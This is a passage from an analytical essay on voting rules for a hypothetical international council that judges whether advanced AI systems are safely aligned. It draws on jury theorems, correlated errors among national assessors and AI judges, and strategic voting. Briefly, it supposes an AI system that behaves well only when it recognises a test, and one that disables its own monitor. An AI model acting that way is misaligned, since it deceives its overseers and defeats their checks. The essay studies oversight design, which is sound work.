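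Shapley and Grofman consider five people, two of whom are each right 90% of the time and three of whom are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the two best judges alone. With the best weights, the group is right 92.7% of the time. The two best judges decide when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides when they don't. Among three people who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the best rule is to follow the third person alone. If the first person improves to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority.

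None of the usual ways to distribute votes among states follows this formula. Forethought's distribution by equity would let the United States settle most questions alone, whatever evidence the other members had. Suppose the leading state is right 80% of the time and eight others are each right 70% of the time. If all nine have one vote each, the majority is right 91.5% of the time, and no other weights do better. Letting the leader decide alone would be justified only if it were right 99.9% of the time. Equity might still be a rough guide to competence if the countries that invest most also have the best access to the systems, but that would justify only a somewhat larger vote, not control.

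Weighting by population has even less to do with evidence, though a council might want it for deciding how much risk to accept. A state with ten times the population of another would get ten times the vote, which would be right if the larger state had a competence of 0.7 and the smaller one 0.52. But a difference in population is no reason to expect that difference in competence.

One vote per state is best if states are equally competent, and it often loses little accuracy if their competence is moderately unequal. In an example from Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, two members are each right 65% of the time and three are each right 80% of the time. The best weighted rule is then right 90.2% of the time and a simple majority 89.0%. Equal votes do much worse if many members have no useful evidence. If three states are each right 80% of the time and six are guessing, a simple majority of the nine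 is right 74% of the time, while a majority of the three alone would be right 90% of the time. A council could let states that can't test AI systems abstain on the factual question and keep their full vote on how much risk is acceptable.

### When nobody knows how competent the states are

Every count and weight above depends on *p*, which nobody has measured, and governments might be worse than chance at judging systems more capable than any yet built. If *p* were 0.3, a larger majority in favour would be stronger evidence that alignment was inadequate. A vote of eight to one in favour would mean that alignment was 99.7% likely to be inadequate, and the eight-vote rule would approve 20% of inadequate systems and 0.04% of adequate ones.

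When evidence is misleading, competent people can be right less often than a coin toss. People who are right more often than not across all the questions they face may still usually be wrong about the confusing ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). Suppose an AI system behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly otherwise. Most assessors who test it will see good behaviour, and the more carefully they repeat the same tests, the more confident they will be.

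Romaniega Sancho (2021) makes this objection mathematically in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*. Without evidence about voters' competence, we should not assume that a voter's chance of being right is more likely to be above one half than below it. If each voter's chance is drawn separately from a distribution centred on one half, the probability that a majority becomes infallible as the group grows is zero. The proof concerns infinitely many voters, so it doesn't give an error rate for nine, but it does mean that anyone who relies on the theorem must show that the voters are competent.

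Shapley and Grofman reply that we can estimate competence from a record of past predictions or, failing that, from the experts' ratings of each other. Grofman and colleagues add that a voter's rate of agreement with the majority can substitute for a record, much as a teacher could mark a true-or-false exam without an answer key by comparing the students' answers. This works only if the majority is usually right. If the evidence has misled most states, the method will rate the most consistently misled states as the most competent.

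Records of past accuracy are better, but they have to come from similar questions. Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, compared the size of majorities with their accuracy in nine domains and found that the relationship took many different forms. A council therefore can't take its value of *p* from medicine or finance. It could ask states to make checkable predictions about each new system, such as whether a safeguard will survive a month of public attacks, and estimate their competence from the results. But skill at such predictions may not carry over to judging systems that could escape control.

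Accuracy below one half is also less damaging if it comes from excessive caution. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich describe a voter who recognises a third of good proposals and three quarters of bad ones. If three quarters of proposals are good, this voter is wrong more often than right. But the voter is still more likely to vote yes on a good proposal than on a bad one, so the vote is useful if the number of yes votes needed for approval is set suitably. Pooling votes does harm only if states vote yes more often on inadequate systems than on adequate ones. That is a narrower worry than low accuracy, though a system that deceives its testers could produce this pattern.

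Another reply is that voters need to be competent only more often than not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem in which the evidence sometimes misleads everyone, but competence exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger groups are then still at least as reliable as smaller ones, but how often the evidence misleads limits how reliable they can become.

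There is good reason to consult nine states rather than one, but the possibility of misleading evidence limits how confident their votes can make the council, which is a serious problem if its standard is strict. Suppose there is a 90% chance that every state has a competence of 0.7, and a 10% chance that the evidence is misleading and every state has a competence of 0.3. If the council starts from even odds, nine yes votes raise the probability of adequacy to just under 90%, and no number of further yes votes could raise it above 90%. If the chance of misleading evidence is only 1%, nine yes votes give 98.95%, still short of a 99% standard. To meet that standard, the council would need grounds other than the vote for thinking that the tests were sound, such as a record of tests on smaller systems that correctly predicted how larger ones behaved.

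## Counting independent judgments when national experts share sources

The required vote counts calculated so far assume that states make mistakes independently. But nine governments may all read the developer's safety report, run the same public tests, hire from the same few laboratories and consult the same AI models, so their nine yes votes could amount to only one independent judgment.

A *common cause* is a shared source, test, teacher or pressure that moves several votes together, even if the voters never speak to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that, in late 2007, asks a group of economists whether a recession is imminent and prevents them from communicating. If the available figures make the banks look much healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will give the wrong answer. They will also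 give the wrong answer if they all interpret accurate figures with the same mistaken theory.

Condorcet's theorem requires the economists' mistakes to be independent even for someone who knows only the right answer. Shared figures or theories usually prevent this, although someone who knew all the common causes could treat the remaining mistakes as independent.

### What nine votes are worth

Let *r* be the average correlation between the errors of two states. It is 0 if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The *effective number of votes* is

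*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The formula compares variances. If *n* states err independently, the share of them that is right has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* across decisions. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The effective number is the size of the smaller group of independent states whose share would vary as much.

| Average correlation | Nine states are worth | Ninety-nine states are worth | Ceiling |
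|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 99 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

However many states join, the effective number of independent votes stays below 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their votes. At a correlation of 0.2, adding ninety states to the original nine would raise the effective number by little more than one.

Correlation can also be negative, meaning that states tend to make different mistakes and correct each other. The effective number is then higher than *n*. Arrhenius and Markström give the extreme case of a group in which exactly a bare majority is right every time, though the members who are right keep changing. The group's majority vote is therefore always correct even though its members are only slightly better than chance.

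Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can stay reliable without full independence, provided that the average correlation is low enough. Arrhenius and Markström state the result as a minimum accuracy for the majority. For equally competent states with an effective number of votes *m*, it works out as

chance of a correct majority ≥ (*p* − ½)² / [(*p* − ½)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*].

This is reassuring for large electorates but not much use to a small council. If *p* is 0.7, the formula guarantees nine independent states only a 63% chance of a correct majority, although the actual chance is 90%. The guarantee exceeds a single state's 70% chance of being right only if *m* is above 12.25. Nine states can't reach that unless their errors are negatively correlated, but a very large group does if *r* is below about 0.08.

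### One test that may decide every vote

Suppose there is an even chance that all nine states adopt the result of one shared test, which is right 70% of the time. Otherwise, they judge independently, each with a 70% chance of being right. Each state is right 70% of the time in both cases, so checking the states' accuracy one by one would not reveal that they sometimes rely on the same test.

The table compares this council with one whose members always judge independently. The *likelihood ratio* of a result is its probability if alignment is adequate divided by its probability if alignment is not adequate.

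| | Always independent | Shared test half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority is right | 90% | 80% |
| Eight-of-nine rule approves an inadequate system | 0.04% | 15% |
| Eight-of-nine rule approves an adequate system | 20% | 45% |
| Likelihood ratio of an 8–1 vote in favour | 377 | 377 |
| Likelihood ratio of a 9–0 vote in favour | 2,050 | 2.5 |

Majority rule loses ten percentage points of accuracy, but the eight-vote rule suffers far more. Requiring eight votes makes wrongful approval almost impossible when assessors are independent, because eight of them would rarely make the same mistake. When they all rely on the shared test, a single failure of that test is enough. The test passes 30% of inadequate systems and decides the vote half the time, which accounts for almost all of the 15% wrongful approval rate.

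If each type of error does the same harm as before, the rule's average harm per proposal rises from 0.42 units to 7.7, compared with 0.5 for never approving anything. Yet the rule is right more often, 65% of the time instead of 60%, because it approves more of the adequate systems. A designer who looked only at accuracy would think that the shared test had improved the rule.

A 9–0 vote in favour is now much weaker evidence than an 8–1 vote. It happens 37% of the time if alignment is adequate and 15% of the time if it is inadequate, in both cases nearly always because the states relied on the shared test. That test can't produce a split vote, so in an 8–1 vote the states must have judged independently, and eight of them still said yes. If the council starts from even odds, adequacy is 99.7% likely after an 8–1 vote and only 71% likely after a 9–0 vote.

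This reversal depends on the shared test influencing every vote. If it can influence only eight states and the ninth always judges for itself, unanimity is again the stronger evidence for someone who sees only the totals, with a likelihood ratio of 5.9 for a 9–0 vote and 1.7 for an 8–1 vote. For someone who also knows which state dissented, an 8–1 vote is almost no evidence (a ratio of 1.1) if the dissenter is the ninth state, because the other eight may just be repeating one result. If the dissenter is one of the eight, the ratio is 377 again.

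The shared-test example also shows that the effective number of votes is a poor guide to majority accuracy. The correlation between two states' errors is 0.5, so the nine votes are equivalent to 1.8 independent votes. Yet the majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more often than a majority of three independent states. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews work by Serguei Kaniovski, which found that competence and pairwise correlation alone do not determine the majority's accuracy. It also depends on whether mistakes occasionally affect the whole group or regularly affect most of it.

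### Following an opinion leader

A shared source often has a less complete influence than the shared test. States may each give some weight to the same respected institute, without all following it on the same occasions. In models of voting, such a source is called an opinion leader. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if each voter separately follows the leader with probability π and otherwise relies on its own judgment, and the leader is as competent as the voters, the correlation between two votes is π². If states follow the leader half the time, the correlation is 0.25, and nine states count as three independent judgments.

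If π is about 0.71, the correlation is 0.5, as in the shared-test case, and the effective number is again 1.8. But the majority is right only 71% of the time instead of 80%. The leader influences most of the council on every vote, so when the leader is wrong, the majority is nearly always wrong too.

According to Braha and de Aguiar, Philip Boland and colleagues showed in 1989 that one highly influential source, or leader, can limit a group's accuracy however large the group is. If voters have a competence of 0.7 and follow the leader more than two sevenths of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08, a very large council is right only when its leader is.

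Deference does not always have this effect. In *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Estlund (1994) constructs a case with a leader who is right 80% of the time and two voters who each agree with the leader 60% of the time. Each voter is also right 60% of the time, and both are right together 36% of the time, as often as independent voters would be. In a comparable case without this deference, each voter is right only 55% of the time. Following the leader therefore makes both voters more competent without correlating their correct votes.

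This works because the voters choose well when to disagree. Estlund finds that, for voters and leaders who are better than chance, deference alone does not correlate correct votes if a voter is right at least as often as it agrees with the leader. Suppose a leader is right 70% of the time, and a voter follows it on seven questions out of ten, picked at random, and votes the other way on the rest. That voter is right only 58% of the time, so it fails the condition. A government might meet the condition if it accepts a leading institute's verdict unless its own engineers find a specific fault, but it probably won't if it accepts the verdict whenever its staff are busy.

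Estlund's example shows that a council can't conclude that its members' errors are correlated just because they listen to the same expert. The example has only two voters, though, and nine states could be independent in every pair without being independent as a group.

### When all the evidence is shared

Sometimes voters have only shared evidence to rely on. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is true of most juries and many expert panels. In their model, the truth affects the shared evidence, which then affects the votes, whereas in Condorcet's model the truth affects each vote separately. For example, if an innocent person's hair blows onto a crime scene, every juror sees the same misleading evidence.

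Dietrich and List accordingly redefine a competent juror as one who is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. Even an ideal observer can be wrong when the evidence is misleading. Adding jurors makes it nearly certain that the majority interprets the evidence correctly, so the chance that the majority is right about the defendant approaches, but does not exceed, the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

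The earlier example of nine states that face a 10% chance of misleading evidence has this structure, so no number of yes votes could raise the probability of adequacy above 90%. The correlation between two states' errors in that example is only 0.06, which would probably seem harmless to anyone who looked at it alone.

The ceiling also limits how strong the evidence from a vote can be. Suppose a set of tests passes 95% of adequate systems and 10% of inadequate ones. A pass is then 9.5 times as likely if alignment is adequate as if it is not, and no number of governments that read the same results can provide stronger evidence than that. A council that starts from even odds and has a standard of proof of 0.99 would need shared results that are at least 99 times as likely if alignment is adequate. Dietrich and List point out that with a demanding enough standard, even a unanimous jury of ten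 million could not justify a conviction.

Some governments will have their own intelligence or access to systems that others can't inspect. Unlike jurors, who can't legally use evidence from outside the courtroom, these governments can use what they know when they vote, which can raise the limit that shared sources place on the vote's accuracy.

Stopping states from talking would be the wrong response. If all nine disclosed their private evidence and agreed on what it showed, they would vote identically, and their effective number of votes would be one. But that vote would be right 90% of the time, because it would draw on everything they knew. Dietrich and Spiekermann likewise think discussion may be crucial to a group's accuracy. Someone might later mistake the nine identical votes for nine separate findings, but states could avoid this by recording their estimates before they confer.

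### When unanimity is a warning

A common cause need not have anything to do with the truth. A powerful state might threaten trade sanctions against any government that votes no. Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, models a court that judges freely most of the time but has a small chance, λ, of coming under someone's control. A captured court convicts unanimously whatever the evidence. If conviction corresponds to approval, the likelihood ratio of a unanimous yes from *n* states is

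[(1 − λ)*p*ⁿ + λ] / [(1 − λ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ + λ].

For nine states with a competence of 0.7, a 1% chance of such pressure reduces the ratio of a 9–0 vote from about 2,050 to 5. Without pressure, all nine would approve an inadequate system only about twice in 100,000 cases, so even rare pressure would produce most of the unanimous approvals of such systems. The ratio of an 8–1 vote remains 377, so a chance of pressure of about 1 in 11,000 is enough to make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than an 8–1 vote.

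Dewan uses this model to explain a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which tried capital cases before 23 or 71 judges and acquitted a defendant whom all of them voted to convict. The rule makes sense only if a unanimous vote falls short of the standard of proof and a vote with one dissent meets it. A council that started from even odds and required 99% confidence would have such a standard, so in theory it should approve at 8–1 and refuse at 9–0.

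A treaty should not copy this rule. A government that wanted approval could ask an ally to vote no for show. Dewan argues that a credible dissent is harder to stage than a unanimous vote, partly because judges must give reasons for it, but the difference might be small among friendly governments. As Dewan acknowledges, the rule also doesn't help against a power that controls a majority and lets everyone else dissent. It would be better to treat a unanimous vote as a reason to investigate where the votes came from.

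Over several votes, the council could also check whether its members disagree as often as independent members would. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers split. By their formula, nine states with a competence of 0.7 would have at least two members on each side in 80% of votes. They would be unanimous in only 4%, compared with 52% in the shared-test case. Sasahara and colleagues call a shortage of disagreement a "dissent deficit", but only after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy, which also produce agreement. If the council had voted only on obviously unsafe proposals, a run of unanimous refusals would reveal little about whether its members judged independently.

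### AI advisers that make the same mistakes

Governments may use AI models to grade safety tests or review a developer's evidence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often such models err together. They asked AI judges which of two answers was better and compared the judges' choices with trusted labels. The main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models each prompted in two ways. On 1,133 pairs of answers, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

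More capable models were more accurate but less independent. On 400 pairs, one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored between 91% and 93%, with a correlation of 0.56. The three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Advice from three companies therefore provided little more independent evidence than advice from one.

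Adding five weaker, open-weight models to six frontier models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. This is consistent with Hossain and colleagues' caution that the effective number does not predict majority accuracy.

The evidence is mixed on whether models from the same developer are more likely to err together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement was substantially higher among accurate models, and also among models with the same developer or base architecture. Hossain and colleagues also found that accurate models err together more, but that the developer had little effect. The correlation was 0.42 among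 frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among three versions of Google's Gemini.

Changing the kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialised decision models and found that their errors were correlated. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to work harder. Some of these may not have been errors, since the human raters also disagreed in places. None of these experiments involved judging whether a powerful system would escape control, so the numbers may not apply there.

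### Where national assessors get their evidence

Nobody seems to have measured how correlated national safety institutes' errors are, but some of what the institutes share is public. The UK's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, so other institutes can run the same tests in the same way. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

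The experts' backgrounds overlap too. Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, early technical leaders at the British and American institutes respectively, had both worked at OpenAI and had written research on AI safety together. Their shared background may well have made both institutes more competent, but it also makes it more likely that both countries' tests would omit an idea that both men had missed.

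Limited access to models also makes states' judgments depend on the same sources. Governments that can't run sensitive tests on a foreign model have to rely on what its developer or its home country's institute tells them. For a system built in the United States, eight of the nine states might be basing their votes on information from Americans.

All this is evidence of shared sources, not shared errors. Two institutes that use the same software can still choose different tasks and interpret the results differently. But the overlap makes it hard to defend assuming that *r* is zero.

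Correlation among a country's own experts makes its vote less accurate, while correlation across countries makes their votes less independent. Suppose each state asks five experts, each right 60% of the time, and votes with their majority. If the experts err independently, the state's vote is right 68% of the time. If they all trained under the same professor and always agree, it is right only 60% of the time. The council has already counted this loss if it measures *p* from the state's votes, and nine such states could still err independently.

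Only correlation across countries reduces the council's effective number of independent votes, and it can be high even if every delegation looks diverse. If all nine states appoint one specialist from each of the same five international schools of thought, the members of each delegation will disagree plenty, but the nine votes will still tend to come out the same way. A rule that requires balanced national panels may therefore improve each vote without making the states' votes more independent of each other.

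### Is a correlated majority still worth having?

A majority of voters who share sources is usually still more accurate than a single voter. In the shared-test case, the majority is right 80% of the time and a typical member 70%. Braha and de Aguiar describe Ladha's 1993 result that, under broad conditions, a majority of voters with a common source of error is still more accurate than an individual, though its advantage shrinks as correlation rises. In their own model, voters copy or oppose each other under the influence of a few committed leaders, and the majority is again more accurate than a randomly chosen voter if voters are better than chance. But the majority can do worse than it would have if voters had listened only to the leaders.

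A majority vote is not always more accurate than its average voter. On 300 pairs of answers from a dataset about safety, the three frontier models in Hossain and colleagues' study were right 71% of the time on average, while their majority was right 68% of the time. Voting didn't improve accuracy here, though the gap is small enough to be chance.

Doing better than a typical member is a low standard for this decision, and meeting it doesn't justify treating the agreement of nine states as 2,050 to 1 evidence that a system is safe.

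### Counting lines of evidence

The council can start by having each state submit, with its vote, a list of the data, tests, contractors, AI models and foreign reports it relied on. Suppose five of the nine states relied on the developer's safety report, three on a joint test and one on its own test, and each of these sources is right 70% of the time. If every state follows its source, the five decide any simple-majority vote, so the council is right only 70% of the time. If the council gave the three sources equal weight instead, it would be right 78% of the time. A 9–0 vote would have a likelihood ratio of about 13, the same as agreement among three sources.

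Before the next proposal, the council could commission several teams to run different tests. One might attack the system's safeguards, another look inside the model for signs of deception, and a third check whether earlier predictions about smaller systems came true. The teams should avoid sharing a contractor or an AI grader if they can, and at least one should get access to the system without going through another state's institute.

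Different tests cost more than one shared test, and a good shared test can be better than several poor ones. Under a simple majority, nine independent tests that are each right 70% of the time are as reliable as one test that is right 90% of the time. If the states could buy a better test than that by pooling their budgets, they should do so. They should then record the result as one line of evidence, however many states are named on the report.

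Somebody has to decide what counts as a separate line, and states will have reasons to argue about it. The council should therefore agree on the criteria before it knows which way the evidence points. It can test its classification on questions with known answers, as Hossain and colleagues recommend for AI judges, by seeing which assessors make the same mistakes. (Some overlap is worth keeping, because it lets the council check states' reports against each other.)

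Counting lines changes what the council should require. If each line is right 70% of the time and the starting odds are even, the council would need at least six independent lines, all favourable, to reach 99% confidence. Three would be enough if each was right 83% of the time.

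## Why a state that wants the right answer may vote against its own evidence

Counting lines of evidence helps only if the states vote according to that evidence. Suppose they care only about a correct decision, no matter whose developers gain, and that they share one standard of proof and again err independently. Even then, a state can have a good reason to vote yes after its tests went badly, or no after they went well.

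### The only case in which a vote matters

In this example, each of the nine states is right 70% of the time and starts from even odds that alignment is adequate, and approval needs all nine votes. One state's tests suggest that alignment is inadequate, and it has to vote without knowing how the others will.

The proposal fails if any other state votes no, so this state's vote changes the outcome only if the other eight all vote yes. It should therefore decide how to vote as if they had. If the others vote according to their own findings, eight yes votes mean eight favourable findings. This state's unfavourable finding cancels one of them, which leaves a lead of seven and makes adequacy 99.7% likely. The state should vote yes despite its own finding, even with a standard of proof of 0.99.

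The state only has to notice that its choice makes no difference unless there are eight yes votes. It doesn't have to expect that outcome, which would happen less than 2% of the time given what it has seen. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007), Timothy Feddersen, who helped develop this argument, describes such a voter as handing the decision from one person with limited information to the group.

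But the other eight states can reason the same way. If all nine voted yes whatever their tests showed, the other eight yes votes would contain no evidence, and each state should go back to trusting its own tests. Neither pattern is a *Nash equilibrium*, an arrangement in which no voter could do better by changing only its own vote.

A simple majority creates the opposite temptation. If five of the nine votes are required, a state's vote decides the outcome only when the other eight split four to four, so their findings cancel out. If the state's own evidence is favourable, adequacy is then 70% likely, which is far below the 99% needed to justify a yes vote, so the state should vote no.

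Most earlier proofs of the jury theorem assumed that people vote sincerely, meaning for the option their own evidence favors. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that sincere voting by everyone is generally not an equilibrium, even when all the voters want the same thing.

The exception is a required count that fits the standard of proof. If approval needs eight of nine votes, a state is pivotal when seven of the others vote yes and one votes no. A favourable finding of its own then makes adequacy 99.7% likely, and an unfavourable one makes it 98.6% likely. With a standard of 0.99, the state should vote yes in the first case and no in the second, so its best vote follows its evidence. In general, starting from even odds, informative voting is an equilibrium if

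(*p*/(1 − *p*))^(2*k* − *n* − 2) ≤ *q*/(1 − *q*) ≤ (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(2*k* − *n*).

Apart from exact ties, this picks out the same count that minimises harm when states vote honestly. For the nine states, it gives these ranges:

| Required count | Standards of proof at which informative voting is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 5 | 30% to 70% |
| 6 | 70% to 92.7% |
| 7 | 92.7% to 98.6% |
| 8 | 98.6% to 99.7% |
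| 9 | 99.7% to 99.95% |

The ranges don't overlap, so no single number of required votes suits states with very different standards. If approval needs eight votes and the others vote informatively, a state with a standard of 0.95 should always vote yes and one with a standard of 0.999 should always vote no. Neither vote would provide any information about alignment, even though both states want the right answer.

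Sincere and informative votes coincide only if the standard lies between 30% and 70%, and in that range the right voting rule is a simple majority. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, likewise find that when a single finding would be enough to decide the verdict of a lone juror, jurors can be relied on to vote with their findings only under majority rule or a rule close to it.

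### Twelve voters who must all agree

In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out how pivotal reasoning affects a jury that must be unanimous to convict. Conviction corresponds to approval here, and convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to wrongful approval. In their example, twelve voters start from even odds of guilt, each with a competence of 0.8 and a standard of proof of 0.9.

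Requiring seven votes for approval fits that standard. Adequacy is 94% likely when seven findings are favourable and five are not, but only 50% likely when they split six to six, so a state with the deciding vote should follow its own evidence. If every state does so, the group approves 0.4% of inadequate systems and refuses 1.9% of adequate ones.

If approval instead required all twelve votes and voters still followed their own evidence, they would approve an inadequate system about four times in a billion, but they would also refuse 93% of adequate ones. They would not keep voting that way, because a voter with unfavourable evidence would change the outcome only when the other eleven all had favourable evidence, which would outweigh that voter's own. In the equilibrium that Feddersen and Pesendorfer calculate, voters with favourable evidence always vote yes, and those with unfavourable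 evidence vote yes about 58% of the time. The group then approves 0.69% of inadequate systems and still refuses 65.4% of adequate ones.

Unanimity therefore produces more wrongful refusals than the seven-vote rule, and also more wrongful approvals, which people adopt it to prevent. At this standard of proof, a wrongful approval does nine times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, and the average harm per proposal is about thirteen times as high under unanimity as under the seven-vote rule.

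When voters with unfavourable evidence vote yes 58% of the time, eleven yes votes and one unfavourable finding make adequacy exactly 90% likely, so a voter with that finding is indifferent between yes and no. If these voters voted yes less often, eleven yes votes would be stronger evidence of adequacy, and each of them would want to vote yes. If they voted yes more often, the evidence would be weaker and each would want to vote no.

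Few people would expect governments to choose their votes at random, and Duggan and Martinelli show that the randomness comes from allowing only two kinds of finding. In their own model, evidence can have any strength, and each juror votes to convict if the evidence of guilt exceeds a fixed cutoff. Strategic voting then means using a different cutoff from the one a juror would use alone. Under unanimity, an institute would vote yes if its results were mildly worrying and no if they were very worrying.

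### Why a larger group doesn't help

More voters would normally reduce both errors, but under unanimity they don't. In equilibrium, the other voters' yes votes together provide just enough evidence to offset one unfavourable finding and bring the probability of adequacy to the standard, however large the group is. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's example, the others' unanimous support is 36 times as likely if alignment is adequate as if it is not. This ratio is the same with a hundred voters, so each yes vote is weaker evidence. As the group grows, voters with unfavourable evidence vote yes more often. Wrongful approvals approach 0.84%, slightly more than with twelve voters, and wrongful refusals approach 70%.

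Under any fixed fraction short of unanimity, the chances of approving an inadequate system and of rejecting an adequate one both shrink toward zero as the group grows. Suppose approval needs two thirds of the votes in a very large group, and each voter's evidence is again correct 80% of the time. In equilibrium, voters with unfavourable evidence vote yes two sevenths of the time. About 86% of the group then vote yes if alignment is adequate, and about 43% if it is not. In a large enough group, the actual share will almost certainly be close to one of these figures, so an adequate system passes the two-thirds threshold and an inadequate one fails. Unanimity cannot separate the two cases in this way, because the yes share for an adequate system cannot exceed 100%.

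Duggan and Martinelli prove a version of this contrast for evidence of varying strength. However, wrongful approvals persist only if no voter has overwhelming evidence against approval. In the twelve-voter example, a voter should vote no if its evidence is more than four times as likely if alignment is inadequate as if it is adequate, because the other eleven votes can't outweigh that. An institute that had recorded a system disabling its own monitor, for example, should vote no, and under unanimity its vote would block approval. A veto is more useful for acting on decisive evidence that only one state has than for combining many weak pieces of evidence.

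The theory also assumes that states have independent evidence. If they share sources, a state has less reason to defer to the others. In the earlier example of eight states that may share a test and a ninth that judges for itself, the ninth should vote no on unfavourable evidence at any standard above about 52%, even if the other eight vote yes. If it mistook the eight votes for eight separate findings, it would defer when it shouldn't, and the council would lose its one independent opinion.

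### Consensus in the draft agreements

These results are a weak objection to the consensus rule in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, because its council starts with only two members. If each is right 91% of the time, two favourable findings just meet a standard of 0.99. A member with an unfavourable finding is pivotal only if the other has a favourable one. The two findings then cancel and leave a 50% chance that alignment is adequate, so the member should vote no. Each state therefore does best by voting with its evidence, as does each inspector in an American and Chinese pair who must both approve a training run.

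The problem would appear if the council grew and kept its voting rule. The table gives the errors for states that are each right 91% of the time and have a standard of 0.99. With nine members and unanimity, a state with unfavourable evidence would vote yes about a third of the time. In the other two cases, informative voting is an equilibrium.

| Council | Inadequate systems approved | Adequate systems refused |
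|---|---|---|
| Two members, both must agree | 0.81% | 17% |
| Nine members, all must agree | 0.024% | 43% |
| Nine members, six must agree | 0.004% | 0.6% |

Adding seven assessors under the consensus rule would make wrongful approvals rarer but block far more adequate systems. A six-vote rule would do much better on both counts.

Unanimity does less harm when assessors are inaccurate and the standard is strict. If nine states are each right only 70% of the time, a standard of 0.99 already requires eight votes. Under unanimity, states with unfavourable evidence would vote yes about 10% of the time, and the average harm would be 0.48 units, compared with 0.42 under the eight-vote rule. This difference grows as testing improves, so a unanimity rule that adds little harm in the first years of an agreement could add much more later.

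Finke's agreement would cover more than thirty countries, but they would vote only on the conditions for relaxing the limit. That vote involves each government's tolerance for risk, so a model in which all voters share one standard fits less well.

### Strategic votes can rescue a bad rule

When voters have the same aims, strategic voters can do at least as well as informative ones under any rule, provided that they settle on the right equilibrium. Andrew McLennan showed in 1998 that whatever way of voting gives such a group its best result is also an equilibrium. If one voter could get a better result by voting differently, the group's result would improve too, so the original result wouldn't have been the best.

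The improvement can be large. When nine states with a competence of 0.7 and a standard of 0.99 vote informatively under a simple majority, they do about ten times as much harm as a council that refuses everything. Strategic states that all reasoned alike would refuse everything under that rule. Even if a state knew that five states had favourable findings, and knew nothing about the other four, adequacy would be only 98.6% likely, which is below the standard.

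In Shapley and Grofman's example, two assessors are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. If each votes according to its own evidence, a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time. If two of the weaker assessors agreed that one would always vote yes and the other always no, their votes would cancel out, and the majority of the remaining three would be right 91.8% of the time. No individual assessor could then make the group more accurate by changing its vote. An observer who saw a state vote yes on every proposal for ten years might suspect bad faith, even if the state was doing so under an arrangement like this one, which makes the group more accurate.

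Nobody would need such an arrangement if votes were given the best weights. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that it is rational for voters to follow their own evidence under the best weighted rule, but not necessarily under rules that give everyone an equal vote.

McLennan's result doesn't determine which equilibrium voters will reach. Duggan and Martinelli point out that if approval needs more than one vote, it is always an equilibrium for everyone to vote no regardless of the evidence, since no single yes vote would change the outcome. If approval needs less than unanimity, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to vote yes regardless of the evidence. A council whose members assumed that every proposal would fail could keep voting no even if they all wanted only the right answer. A treaty whose rule makes informative voting an equilibrium at least gives states an obvious way to vote.

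### If disagreement leads to another hearing

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, a jury that can't agree acquits the defendant. But according to Povilonis (2026), 49 American states require a unanimous verdict both to convict and to acquit in serious criminal cases, and a jury that reaches neither is hung, which may lead to a new trial.

A vote can now be pivotal in two ways. A no vote blocks approval if everyone else votes yes, and a yes vote blocks a final refusal if everyone else votes no. With nine states, a state whose own evidence is unfavourable is more than twice as likely to be in the second case as in the first. A state also risks less by holding out, since that leads to another hearing rather than a final decision.

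*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) shows that nonstrategic voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions once a model allows for mistrials. When jurors vote that way, a unanimity rule leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

A council on AI probably couldn't rely on this defence. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a failed vote amounts to a refusal. The treaty could instead provide for new tests and a second vote, but states would know how the first vote had gone. *A theory of hung juries and informative voting* (Kojima and Takagi, 2010) finds that when later jurors know about earlier hung juries, informative voting can't be an equilibrium under any voting rule unless jurors recognise guilt and innocence equally well. Safety tests are unlikely to be equally accurate for adequate and inadequate systems. A second vote might still be worthwhile because of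 the new evidence, but states wouldn't necessarily vote according to that evidence.

### Talking before the vote

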